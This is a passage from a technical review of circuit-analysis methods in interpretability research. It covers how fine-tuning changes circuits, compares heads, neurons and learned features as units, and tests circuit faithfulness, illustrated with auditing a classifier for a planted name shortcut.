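| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the Llama-7B circuit's heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% |

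Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1 percent. The heads also had the same functions in all four models. Some track the position of the correct object in the list, and others use this position to find the object and copy it to the output. When the researchers replaced the position heads' outputs with those from a prompt about the third box, the models tended to name the third object in the original prompt.

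Prakash and colleagues then used cross-model patching to find out why the arithmetic models do better. Patching the heads that copy the object raised Llama-7B to the level of the fine-tuned models, but these heads come last in the circuit, so this result doesn't locate the change very precisely. Patching the heads that transmit the position also helped substantially. This result is more informative because the base model's own copying heads then had to use the patched information.

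"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" concludes that fine-tuning strengthens the existing circuit and adds components to it. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the second is less certain. The circuits for Goat and FLoat have 175 heads each, but the search started with 200 candidate heads for these models and only 90 for Llama-7B, so some of the difference in size comes from that choice. Also, keeping only Goat's 175 heads in Llama-7B raised its accuracy from 66 to 77 percent. This suggests that many of the "added" heads could already help in the base model, although removing heads that worked against the correct answer may also explain the gain.

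Prakash and colleagues call the larger circuits approximate supersets of the original. If a head is counted once for each group it belongs to, 54 of the 72 original heads reappear in the same group in Goat's circuit. The comparison leaves out the MLP blocks, which the researchers kept in every circuit.

### Mathematics: more change in the connections

Llama-7B could track entities fairly well before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that this makes it a poor guide to practical fine-tuning, where the base model often does badly at first. They chose five kinds of mathematical task that Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, could rarely do. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18 to 79 percent on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 16 to 92 percent on continuing number sequences.

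For the main analysis, they fine-tuned with LoRA, saved the model at ten points during training, and searched for a circuit in the base model and each saved version. They used EAP-IG and kept the top 5 percent of edges. To measure how fast the circuit changed, they calculated

Δ = (1/n) Σₜ (number of changes from version t to version t + 1) / S₀,

where n is the number of steps between versions and S₀ is the number of nodes or edges in the first circuit. They calculated Δ separately for nodes and edges. On three tasks that they compared in detail, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Most of the added and removed edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. Edges also changed more than nodes with full fine-tuning, with two other efficient training methods, and in two larger models.

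Some of this difference follows from how the measures work. A component leaves the circuit only when all its edges do. In a hypothetical circuit with 100 components and 1,000 edges, training could replace 300 edges with new ones between the same components, and the node measure would still be zero. The measures also give every change equal weight, so an edge that falls just below the 5 percent cut-off counts as much as the loss of the strongest edge.

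Wang, Hu and colleagues report a faithfulness of about 78 percent or more for the base model's circuits on the tasks in their main analysis. But they measure faithfulness by comparing each circuit with the model it came from, and the base model usually gives the wrong answer. A faithful base circuit can therefore reproduce the model's mistakes, so we shouldn't assume that it is an early version of the circuit that does the arithmetic correctly after fine-tuning.

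### Using the changes to guide training

The researchers also tested whether the edge changes are useful for setting ranks in LoRA, where the rank determines how many trainable weights each addition has. Their method, CircuitLoRA, gives a higher rank to the five layers with the most edge changes. The table compares it with ordinary LoRA and with a control that gives the higher rank to five random layers.

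| Method | Trainable share of weights | Addition and subtraction up to 300 | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 everywhere | 0.88% | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 everywhere | 1.75% | 80.5% | 92.7% |
| Rank 32 in five random layers, 8 elsewhere | 0.72% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| CircuitLoRA, rank 32 in five chosen layers, 8 elsewhere | 0.72% | 82.7% | 92.2% |

Averaged over five training runs, CircuitLoRA's advantage over random layers was 10.5 points on sequences but only half a point on multiplication and division. CircuitLoRA also used a higher learning rate in the chosen layers on most tasks, and the paper doesn't report whether the random layers also got the higher rate. If they didn't, the learning rate may account for some of the gain.

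Choosing the layers requires a circuit from the fine-tuned model, so the developer has to train the model once before training it again more efficiently. For an auditor, the result is modest evidence that the edge changes identify layers where training matters, but it doesn't show what the new connections do.

### Yes-or-no questions about medical research

Xilin Wang's undergraduate thesis, *Unveiling Biomedical Question Answering Pathways in Large Language Models* (2025), comes closer to classification because the model has only two possible answers. Wang fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on PubMedQA, a collection of research questions to be answered from the abstracts of medical papers, leaving out questions whose answer is "maybe". The thesis compares the circuits before and after fine-tuning, using edge attribution patching on 100 questions. The counterfactual is the same question without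 the abstract.

The two models shared 17 of their 100 highest-scoring edges. The base model's circuit contained 55 heads and the fine-tuned model's contained 56, with 28 in common. All the MLP blocks except the last appeared in both circuits. Wang suggests that the MLP blocks are a stable core that extracts biomedical knowledge, while the heads adapt to the task.

These counts are weak evidence for that contrast. The model has 512 heads but only 16 MLP blocks, so a circuit of 100 edges can easily include nearly all the blocks. Two random selections of 55 and 56 heads would share about six, so an overlap of 28 is substantial, and the heads in both models may be more stable than they look.

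Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 63 to 67 percent, but macro F1, which gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, fell from 0.63 to 0.51 because the model now predicted "yes" too often. Without the abstracts, the fine-tuned model was still 64 percent accurate. Some of the differences between the circuits may therefore reflect a bias toward "yes" rather than better use of the abstracts. The thesis reports no faithfulness test for either circuit, and removing the abstracts leaves the paired prompts misaligned, so I would treat its counts as suggestive only.

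### Whether the findings conflict

Prakash and colleagues, who studied entity tracking, say that fine-tuning enhances a circuit, while Wang, Hu and colleagues, who studied mathematical tasks, say that it forms a new one. The first group counted heads, and the second found that nodes change less than edges. These measurements are easier to reconcile than the conclusions, because the same heads could remain important in both cases while the connections between them change. The PubMedQA results are consistent with this, since half the heads but only 17 percent of the edges are in common.

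The type of training also differs. Goat and FLoat learned arithmetic, and their improvement at tracking entities was a side effect. Pythia was trained on the tasks used to test it, and it had much more to learn. A classifier fine-tuned on labelled examples is more like Pythia because it trains directly on its task, but it may have less to learn, since a base model may already represent something as common as sentiment very well.

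Wang, Hu and colleagues tested each model's circuit only in that model. Running Pythia's original circuit inside the fine-tuned model, as Prakash and colleagues did with their models, would make the comparison much clearer. If the original circuit recovered most of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, the many edge changes would matter less than they seem to.

A comparison also needs a measure of how much circuits vary without fine-tuning. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides this baseline for anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions shared 64 to 66 percent of their top edges, while circuits for low and high anchors within a single model shared 66 to 71 percent. On this task, instruction tuning changed the top edges only slightly more than changing the anchor did.

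In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) studied a fine-tuned security model that classifies scripts as malicious or harmless. He found that it uses the same general route as a related general-purpose model, but that different late heads dominate.

### When the heads stay the same but their inputs change

Even if the same heads are important in both models, the change may be in other weights. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user who says "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. It read the answer from the logits of the option letters, as with a classifier that answers with label tokens.

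In three models, replacing the outputs of eight heads with their outputs from runs without the cue reversed 69 to 92 percent of the switches to the wrong answer. Copying the base model's query and output weights for the important heads into the fine-tuned model barely changed how often it followed the cue, so these weights don't account for the difference between the models. The heads may still behave differently because they receive different inputs from other layers.

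Gupta and colleagues also compared each of two models just before and just after its final stage of training, which made it more sensitive to cues. They ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that read the cue. When the cue was a suggested answer, this moved sensitivity 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other version's level. Later controls swapped attention patterns in random sets of six layers, excluding the middle layers and those containing the important heads. None moved sensitivity as much as 30 percent of the way. The change evidently lay largely in where earlier layers attend, which a comparison of the eight heads' weights would have missed.

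The study's chat-format comparison was unfair because four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in that format, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change. In this comparison, fine-tuning seemed to make four models more likely to follow cues, but the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four when the base and fine-tuned versions both read plain text. An auditor should therefore check that the base model can do the task in the chosen format before concluding that fine-tuning created a fault.

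### A classifier with a new output layer

The film-review classifier answers "A" or "B", so we can also compute base GPT-2's margin between those letters on the same prompt. That margin may be a poor guide to the review's class, because GPT-2 might favour the same letter for every review. If a classifier has a new output layer instead, its base model has no class scores. Attaching the classifier's output layer to the base model would produce numbers, but the base model was not trained to produce final vectors that work with that layer.

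One solution is to train a linear probe on the base model's final vectors, as Hatua did for sentiment in GPT-2. A fair comparison requires training a second probe the same way on the fine-tuned model and comparing the circuits behind the two probe scores. The training reviews shouldn't contain the planted names, or the probe could learn the shortcut from them, even on the base model. The main drawback is that the circuit then explains a probe's score rather than the classifier's decision.

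Patching in the opposite direction avoids this problem, because the classifier always has a margin. The researcher runs the classifier on a review with the planted name and on its neutral version, each time replacing one head's output with the same head's output from the base model on the same text. The researcher uses the difference between the two margins for comparison, since base activations may shift both for reasons unrelated to the name.

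Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the name normally changes the margin by 2.0 and that replacing head 11.2's output with the base model's reduces this to 0.8. Much of the shortcut then depends on something that fine-tuning changed in this head or before it. To find out which, the researcher can restore only the head's original weights and keep the classifier's own residual stream as its input. If the name's effect stays near 2.0, the important change was probably earlier, perhaps in the MLP blocks at the actor's name. If it falls to about 0.8, the head's own weights matter. Repeating both swaps with other heads in the layer, and checking accuracy on ordinary reviews, would show whether the effect is specific to head 11.2 or whether mixing the two models disrupts the classifier.

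## Components, neurons and learned features compared

The circuits described so far consist of attention heads and MLP blocks, which are large units. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and a feature dictionary for the same block may contain tens of thousands of features. Falling back from features to components loses that detail, and individual neurons might be a better compromise.

No published study appears to have tried both approaches on the same fine-tuned classifier, so the closest comparisons use general language models. In the most thorough of these, large and small units fail in opposite ways.

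### Measuring consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani argue that a circuit should be consistent and specific, as well as reproduce the model's behaviour. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same units matter on every input. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

The experiments used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, none of which was a fine-tuned classifier. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, completing Wang and colleagues' two-name sentences, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering easy and hard science questions. Four of these tasks resemble classification with label tokens because the answer is a letter, "true" or "false".

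For each of 1,000 inputs per task, the researchers scored every unit with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10 percent. Call this set Cᵢ for input i. The task's circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of these sets. Reuse is the average share of an input's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = (1/n) Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

If 20 heads matter for one film review and 15 of them also matter for most other reviews, the reuse for that review is 0.75. When average reuse is low, no single list of units describes how the model does the task.

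To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated whole circuits and tested the model on 200 new inputs per task. For task A,

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on A without A's circuit) − (average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit).

They did all this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
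|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent but hardly specific. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm as ablating the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are specific, but few of the neurons recur from one input to the next. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern.

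### Why component circuits overlap

The gap for components is small because circuits for different tasks contain many of the same parts. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. If an auditor uses one method's ranking to identify "the heads responsible for sentiment", the result may depend as much on the method as on the classifier.

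Some of this overlap was almost inevitable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so each input's circuit contained about 24 of them. Nearly all of the components EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of those. Two sets of 24 blocks drawn from 26 must share at least 22. Removing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin the model's performance on any task, and the gap would then be close to zero even if a few heads were highly specific.

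RelP selected more heads in the two Gemma models, where the gap rose to about 13 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, the gap stayed within about a point of zero, even though heads made up roughly half or more of most RelP circuits. However, ablating RelP's component circuits usually did only slightly more damage than ablating random components of the same types, so these circuits are not a strong test of specificity either.

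One task, addition, did have components of its own. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, the models lost 95 percent of their accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. On the other five tasks, the components that two circuits shared mattered most. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to the relevant words whatever the task was. These shared components probably do general work that almost any task requires.

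Specificity between tasks matters less for a fine-tuned classifier, since a film-review classifier, for example, does not need to do arithmetic. It matters more whether the components that cause a fault are separate from those that produce correct decisions. In the film-review classifier they largely were, since ablating the label heads removed most of the planted name's effect and barely changed accuracy on the original names. But Eshuijs and colleagues ablated only heads. Their circuit also includes the first MLP block, and Li and Subramani's results suggest that removing a whole block would do much broader damage.

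### Sparse features behave much like neurons

Learned features might combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using one SAE from the public Gemma Scope collection for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers.

Features were about as specific as neurons. The average gap was 28.3 percent of the model's original accuracy for features, 29.7 percent for neurons and −0.2 percent for components. Features were only slightly more consistent than neurons, with an average reuse of 17.3 percent compared with 9.4 percent. Most of that difference came from addition, where reuse was 41 percent for features and 4 percent for neurons. Component reuse was at least 91 percent on every task. SAEs with four times as many features were no more consistent on the three tasks tested.

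The main advantage of features was that their circuits were smaller, with an average of 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons in the neuron circuits. This leaves about a tenth as many units to interpret, although someone must first train the dictionaries.

In the two-name task, the model's circuit had 256 features that recurred in at least half of the sentences, but ablating all of them left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each sentence's own top features instead made the correct name more than 100,000 times less likely. The recurring features apparently encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence, so a consistent set of features can miss them.

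The film-review classifier receives the same instructions and answer options with every review, so features for the prompt would recur in nearly every circuit. A feature for an actor who appears in 0.3 percent of the reviews would never reach a threshold of half the inputs, which would be a serious problem in an audit. The auditor would have to build a separate circuit from the suspicious reviews, whether it consisted of components, neurons or learned features.

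The experiments may also understate how much a complete set of features would matter. Li and Subramani kept the SAEs' error terms at their original values during every ablation, so any task information in those terms survived. The variance the SAEs left unexplained ranged from 6 percent in the first layer to 53 percent near the end.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

A feature circuit can be small enough for a person to read in full. Marks and colleagues relied on this to repair a classifier, even though they had no labelled examples that would have revealed its fault.

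The researchers took short biographies from a public collection and trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could label every example correctly using only gender. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The researchers built one classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and another on Gemma 2 2B.

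They then searched for the SAE features that affected each classifier's answers, and found 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession, based on the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted. One of these promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. They set the irrelevant features to zero and, in a second version, also retrained the output layer on the same biased biographies.

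| Classifier | Pythia-70M, all | Pythia-70M, worst group | Gemma 2 2B, all | Gemma 2 2B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Features removed, output layer retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Neurons removed, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

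The retrained classifiers did almost as well as classifiers trained on balanced data, and they nearly stopped following gender. Pythia's output originally matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time, which fell to 52.0 percent, close to chance. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing, so the result depended on which features were removed.

The search didn't need matched pairs of biographies, because the researchers used single inputs to estimate the effect of setting each feature to zero. In principle, nobody had to suspect gender beforehand. But the people judging the features had chosen the data for its gender cue, so the test was not quite blind. An auditor without that knowledge might keep some of the features the researchers removed, although features for female-associated language would look suspicious in any profession classifier.

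The classifier was also unusually well suited to SAEs, because Marks and colleagues trained only a linear output layer and left the language model's weights unchanged. SAEs for the language model therefore described the classifier's activations too. They might have described them less well if the whole network had been fine-tuned.

In this method, the error term is a node in the circuit, with its own estimated effect. At each position and each part of the network that has an SAE, the circuit can include individual features and one error node for everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The error node is a vector of hundreds of numbers, so nobody can label it the way they would a feature. The repair left the error nodes in place, and any gender information they contained must have been too weak to compete with profession information when the output layer was retrained.

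Error nodes matter more on other tasks. When Marks and colleagues left the residual stream's error nodes out of their circuits for matching verbs to subjects, the models' performance fell severely. In an early version of the work, they noticed that error nodes generally had a smaller share of the effect in circuits built with better SAEs.

### Which neurons to count

Neurons performed badly in the profession experiment and also looked inefficient on the verb tasks. About 100 features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's preference for the correct verb, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 500 features and 50,000 neurons.

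*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons of this kind counted the wrong values as neurons. An MLP block expands its input into a longer list of hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and then mixes them to produce its output. Earlier work counted the coordinates of the output as neurons, while this paper counts the hidden values. Applying the nonlinear function to each hidden value separately encourages individual hidden values to take on distinct roles during training, and nothing similar does so for the output coordinates.

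On the same verb tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of hidden values were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With integrated gradients, features still had a small advantage over neurons, but it disappeared when the researchers scored the neurons with RelP. About 200 neurons selected with RelP reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. The neurons also performed well when the search used only single sentences instead of matched pairs.

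These neurons need no training and have no reconstruction error, which removes one of the main reasons to accept a dictionary's faults. Results on Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark are consistent with this. Arora and colleagues report that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark's circuit-finding track. Mueller and colleagues found that, on the track for finding meaningful features, SAE features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of hidden vectors, and a method trained on labelled counterfactuals did best.

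Features seem to have a clearer advantage over neurons in vision models. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares the two on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. For a standard image classifier, faithfulness averaged 94.1 percent for feature circuits and 61.4 percent for neuron circuits over a range of circuit sizes. However, the dictionaries covered the residual stream. If the neurons were coordinates of that stream, they have the same weakness as MLP outputs. Changing the scoring method to correct noisy gradients raised the faithfulness of neuron circuits from 26.3 to 61.4 percent, a larger gain than the remaining gap between neurons and features.

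A circuit of 200 neurons may be compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that neurons rarely recur, even though both studies counted hidden values. Li and Subramani kept the top 10 percent of neurons for each input, or about 24,000 in Gemma 2 2B. Most of those probably have tiny effects, and their ranking could easily change from one input to the next. Reuse stayed far below that of components when the researchers kept only the top 1 percent, but this is still about 2,400 neurons. The verb sentences also follow four fixed templates, so the same neurons are more likely to recur in them than in film reviews.

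A circuit of MLP neurons would not show how the actor's name reaches the last token, because MLP neurons can't move information between tokens. RelP also treats attention weights as fixed, so its scores would leave out any effect the neurons have on where the label heads attend.

The other problem is the number of neurons to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found a circuit of 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They selected 23 whose machine-written descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that promote a capital city. Rescaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. A single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. These results are good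 evidence that some neurons have clear roles, but the explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons in the circuit.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons work as well as features, some of the features may be copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A transcoder feature has one direction that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the output. They call a feature a neuron feature if both directions have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same neuron.

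In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6 to 37 percent of the dictionary, with larger shares in larger models. They accounted for 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations there because they activated much more often than other features. They were much rarer in early layers.

Neuron features were also more reproducible. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and looked for features that appeared in both. In dictionaries with about 256,000 features, only 20,400 had a close match in the other dictionary, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. Quadrupling the dictionary size added just 1,600 reproducible features.

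Shabalin and Piotrowski tested which features follow the MLP block's own computation by comparing how small input changes affect the transcoder's output and the block's output. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. Neuron features alone matched that score, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. A feature can therefore help reconstruct the block's output without being part of how the block produces it.

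Their replacement experiment supports this. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block and trained a linear correction for the output. The modified model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model with transcoders, even though the transcoders reconstructed the blocks' outputs more accurately. Low reconstruction error is evidently not enough to show that a dictionary has captured what drives the model's behaviour.

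Features still have an advantage when the concept is very specific. The researchers collected 1,500 two-word phrases and, for each one, picked the feature and the neuron that best predicted its presence. The text that activated the feature most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. An actor's first name and surname form such a phrase, so a transcoder could reveal a planted name that no single neuron represents, if the name was common enough in the transcoder's training text.

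At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but at lower activations they were harder to interpret because they responded to a wider mixture of things. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several meanings. The transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time and produced cleaner features for the colour.

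Shabalin and Piotrowski studied mainly base models and used automated measures of interpretability, so we don't know whether fine-tuning a classifier makes its neurons more or less distinct.

### When a feature's effect depends on a cutoff

Feature circuits also include connections, which can be less reliable than the features. Researchers often draw these connections in an attribution graph, which estimates how changing one feature would affect each feature in a later layer. The estimate usually covers only features that were already active.

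Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, points out that this causes errors in SAEs that keep only a fixed number of features. Such an SAE scores every feature, keeps those with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so a small change in the scores can replace one feature with another.

Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and the scores are 3.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C, so A and B are active. The researcher then switches off an earlier feature, which lowers B's score by 0.2 and doesn't change the others. The attribution graph predicts that B's activation will fall from 1.0 to 0.8 and C's will stay at zero. But B now scores less than C, so B's activation falls to zero and C's rises to 0.9.

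In five pairs of public SAEs for small Pythia models, switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. When it did, the features that became active or inactive accounted for an average of 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in activations. In a pair of SAEs that kept every feature with a positive score, such features accounted for only 5 percent, because a feature's activation changes gradually as its score crosses zero instead of jumping.

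Li proposes adding the predicted changes to every score and then selecting the top features again. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But it made predictions of the model's output worse on the verb task. The features that enter and leave the active set add up to a larger change than occurs in the network. So an attribution graph that is wrong about which features change can still predict the verdict better than a more accurate one.

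Someone auditing a classifier can avoid the problem by switching the feature off and running the classifier again. This measures the feature's effect exactly, and in Li's timings it was also faster than the improved graph.

### Choosing a unit

The table summarizes these results. Its entries on consistency and specificity come from general language models, so they are only a guide to what a fine-tuned classifier would show.

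| Question | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do they reveal? | Where the decision forms and how information moves between words | What an MLP block responds to and adds | Which concepts are present, including specific phrases |
| Do the same units matter on every input? | Mostly | Rarely | Rarely, but slightly more often than neurons |
| Are they specific to a task? | Hardly, especially MLP blocks | Yes, on most tasks | Yes, on most tasks |
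| What do they leave out? | The separate roles within each unit | Attention heads | The error term |
| How much labelling do they need? | Separate experiments for each group of heads | Hundreds of neurons, with machine-written descriptions for some models | Dozens of features in the smallest circuits, hundreds in others |
| Have they been useful for editing? | Yes, for the planted actor's name | Yes, for changing answers about state capitals | Yes, for removing gender from a profession classifier |

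Features are the best choice for someone who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a classifier, and components are more useful once they suspect a particular cause. For a late MLP block, neurons are worth trying before training a dictionary, because many of the dictionary's most active features may be copies of neurons.

A circuit's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to interpret. The few heads in the film-review circuit took several kinds of experiment to interpret, while the profession classifier's 67 features only had to be read, though someone had to judge each one. In the residual replacement study of vision transformers, about 6,600 features were labelled by hand, and those in the middle layers were the hardest to understand.

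### Finding the place first and the features second

Researchers can also combine the units. They can use patching to find the few places that matter, then look for neurons or features only there. In the film-review classifier, path patching leads back to the first MLP block at the actor's name. Researchers could train a transcoder for that block alone and compare its feature activations on the planted name and a neutral name. The features that differ most would be candidates for the shortcut, and ablating them at the name's position would show how much of the margin depends on them.

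This would avoid the weaknesses of each method used alone. Li and Subramani's results suggest that the first MLP block would appear in almost any circuit, so knowing that it matters does little to explain this particular fault. The transcoder could separate the block's response to the actor from everything else the block does. The researcher would already have the matched reviews from the patching, so would not need to search through every feature in the network. Training a dictionary for the first layer alone also takes about a twelfth of the computation needed for all 12.

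The closest existing example is addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which Feucht and colleagues traced to 28 neurons in one MLP block. Shabalin and Piotrowski then searched three transcoders for features that affect the same part of the block's output. Most of the features they found matched the 28 neurons, and ablating the matching features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. The remaining features had no strong effect. The learned features therefore mostly confirmed the neuron-level result. They might add more in the film-review classifier, where the relevant block is in the first layer and features are less likely to be copies of neurons.

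The search can also go in the other direction, starting from the parts of a feature circuit that nobody can label. Marks and colleagues give each location its own error node, so a large effect at one of these nodes shows where the dictionary is missing something important. If much of the name's effect in the film-review classifier passed through the error node for the attention output in layer 11, the auditor could start by patching the 12 heads in that layer instead of all 144. This would require separate dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs, since an error in the residual stream could come from any earlier layer.

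## Testing whether a circuit is right

A circuit search always returns a result, because some components rank highest even when none explains much, so the researcher has to test the result separately. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour on its own, necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and minimal if it contains no unneeded components. A circuit can easily pass one of these tests and fail another.

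### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

Let m(N) be the margin of the full network, m(C) the margin when only the circuit keeps its original values, m(N∖C) the margin when only the circuit loses them, and m(∅) the margin when every component does. Then

sufficiency = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

necessity = (m(N) − m(N∖C)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

The first formula is the faithfulness score defined earlier.

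Suppose the film-review classifier has learned two routes for responding to the planted name. In one, MLP block 0 passes the name to head A. In the other, MLP block 1 passes it to head B. Either route alone moves the margin 2 points towards "negative", and both together also move it 2 points. Head C attends to commas and has no effect on the margin.

| Proposed circuit | Sufficiency | Necessity |
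|---|---|---|
| Block 0 and head A | 1 | 0 |
| Heads A and B | 0 | 1 |
| Both blocks, heads A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Both blocks, heads A, B and C | 1 | 1 |

The first circuit is sufficient but not necessary, because the second route still works without it. The second circuit is necessary, but it isn't enough on its own because the heads receive no information about the name when the blocks have neutral values.

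Minimality should separate the last two circuits, but the obvious test doesn't. If we remove one component at a time from the third circuit, the margin never changes, because the other route always takes over. Every part looks superfluous. Wang and colleagues used a better test in their study of GPT-2 small. A component v belongs in the circuit if there is some set K of other circuit components for which

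|m(C∖K) − m(C∖(K ∪ {v}))|

is large. Once block 1 and head B are gone, removing head A costs 2 points, so head A belongs. Removing head C never costs anything, so the fourth circuit isn't minimal.

Wang and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and the full network and checking whether both responded the same way. This test exposes the route missing from the first circuit, because without head A the circuit loses the whole effect of the name while the full network keeps it. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only test a sample.

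### Why the control must match the circuit

Removing parts of a network usually does some damage, whatever the parts do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* therefore measures necessity against a control, a random set of components from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

The control has the same number of attention heads and the same number of MLP blocks as the circuit. Matching only the total number of components would be misleading. For example, if a circuit in GPT-2 small has two MLP blocks and two heads, a control of four components drawn at random from all 156 has a 72 percent chance of containing no MLP blocks.

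Suppose the classifier's accuracy is 80 percent, and 50 percent without the circuit. Removing four random heads lowers it to 78 percent, while removing a matched control of two random MLP blocks and two random heads lowers it to 55 percent. The circuit's necessity is 0.35 when compared with the random heads but 0.06 when compared with the matched control, so most of its apparent importance came from removing MLP blocks. A matched control isn't always available, because a circuit that contains most of the blocks leaves few others to sample.

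The control mattered on true-or-false expressions, where the same components recurred across inputs but removing them did little more harm than removing the control.

When a circuit consists of edges, a random set of edges is a weak baseline because it may not connect the input to the output. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that each of their 75 circuits outperformed 100 random edge sets of the same size, but they did not require the random edges to be connected. A stricter control is a random circuit built from complete paths from input to output.

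### How the score depends on the method

Two researchers can get very different scores for the same circuit if they test it differently. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the method on well-known circuits, including the one Wang and colleagues had found for sentences with two names.

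Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's margin. They replaced whole components with average values, except at the token positions where the circuit was supposed to use them. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead of components, the scores rose substantially. With edges and specific token positions, the median was well over 100 percent, even though this version best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues ignored token positions or used activations from individual counterfactual inputs instead of averages, although the latter difference was statistically significant only for whole components. The number of sentences used to compute the averages also affected the result.

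The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the planted name moves the margin by 4.0 on one review and 0.2 on another, and the circuit alone moves it by 3.0 and 0.4. Dividing the average circuit effect by the average full effect gives 81 percent. Dividing for each review first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average to about 138 percent. The second method gives equal weight to both reviews, even though the name determines the verdict on one and hardly matters on the other. Miller and colleagues found that this method also gave substantially higher scores on the two-name circuit.

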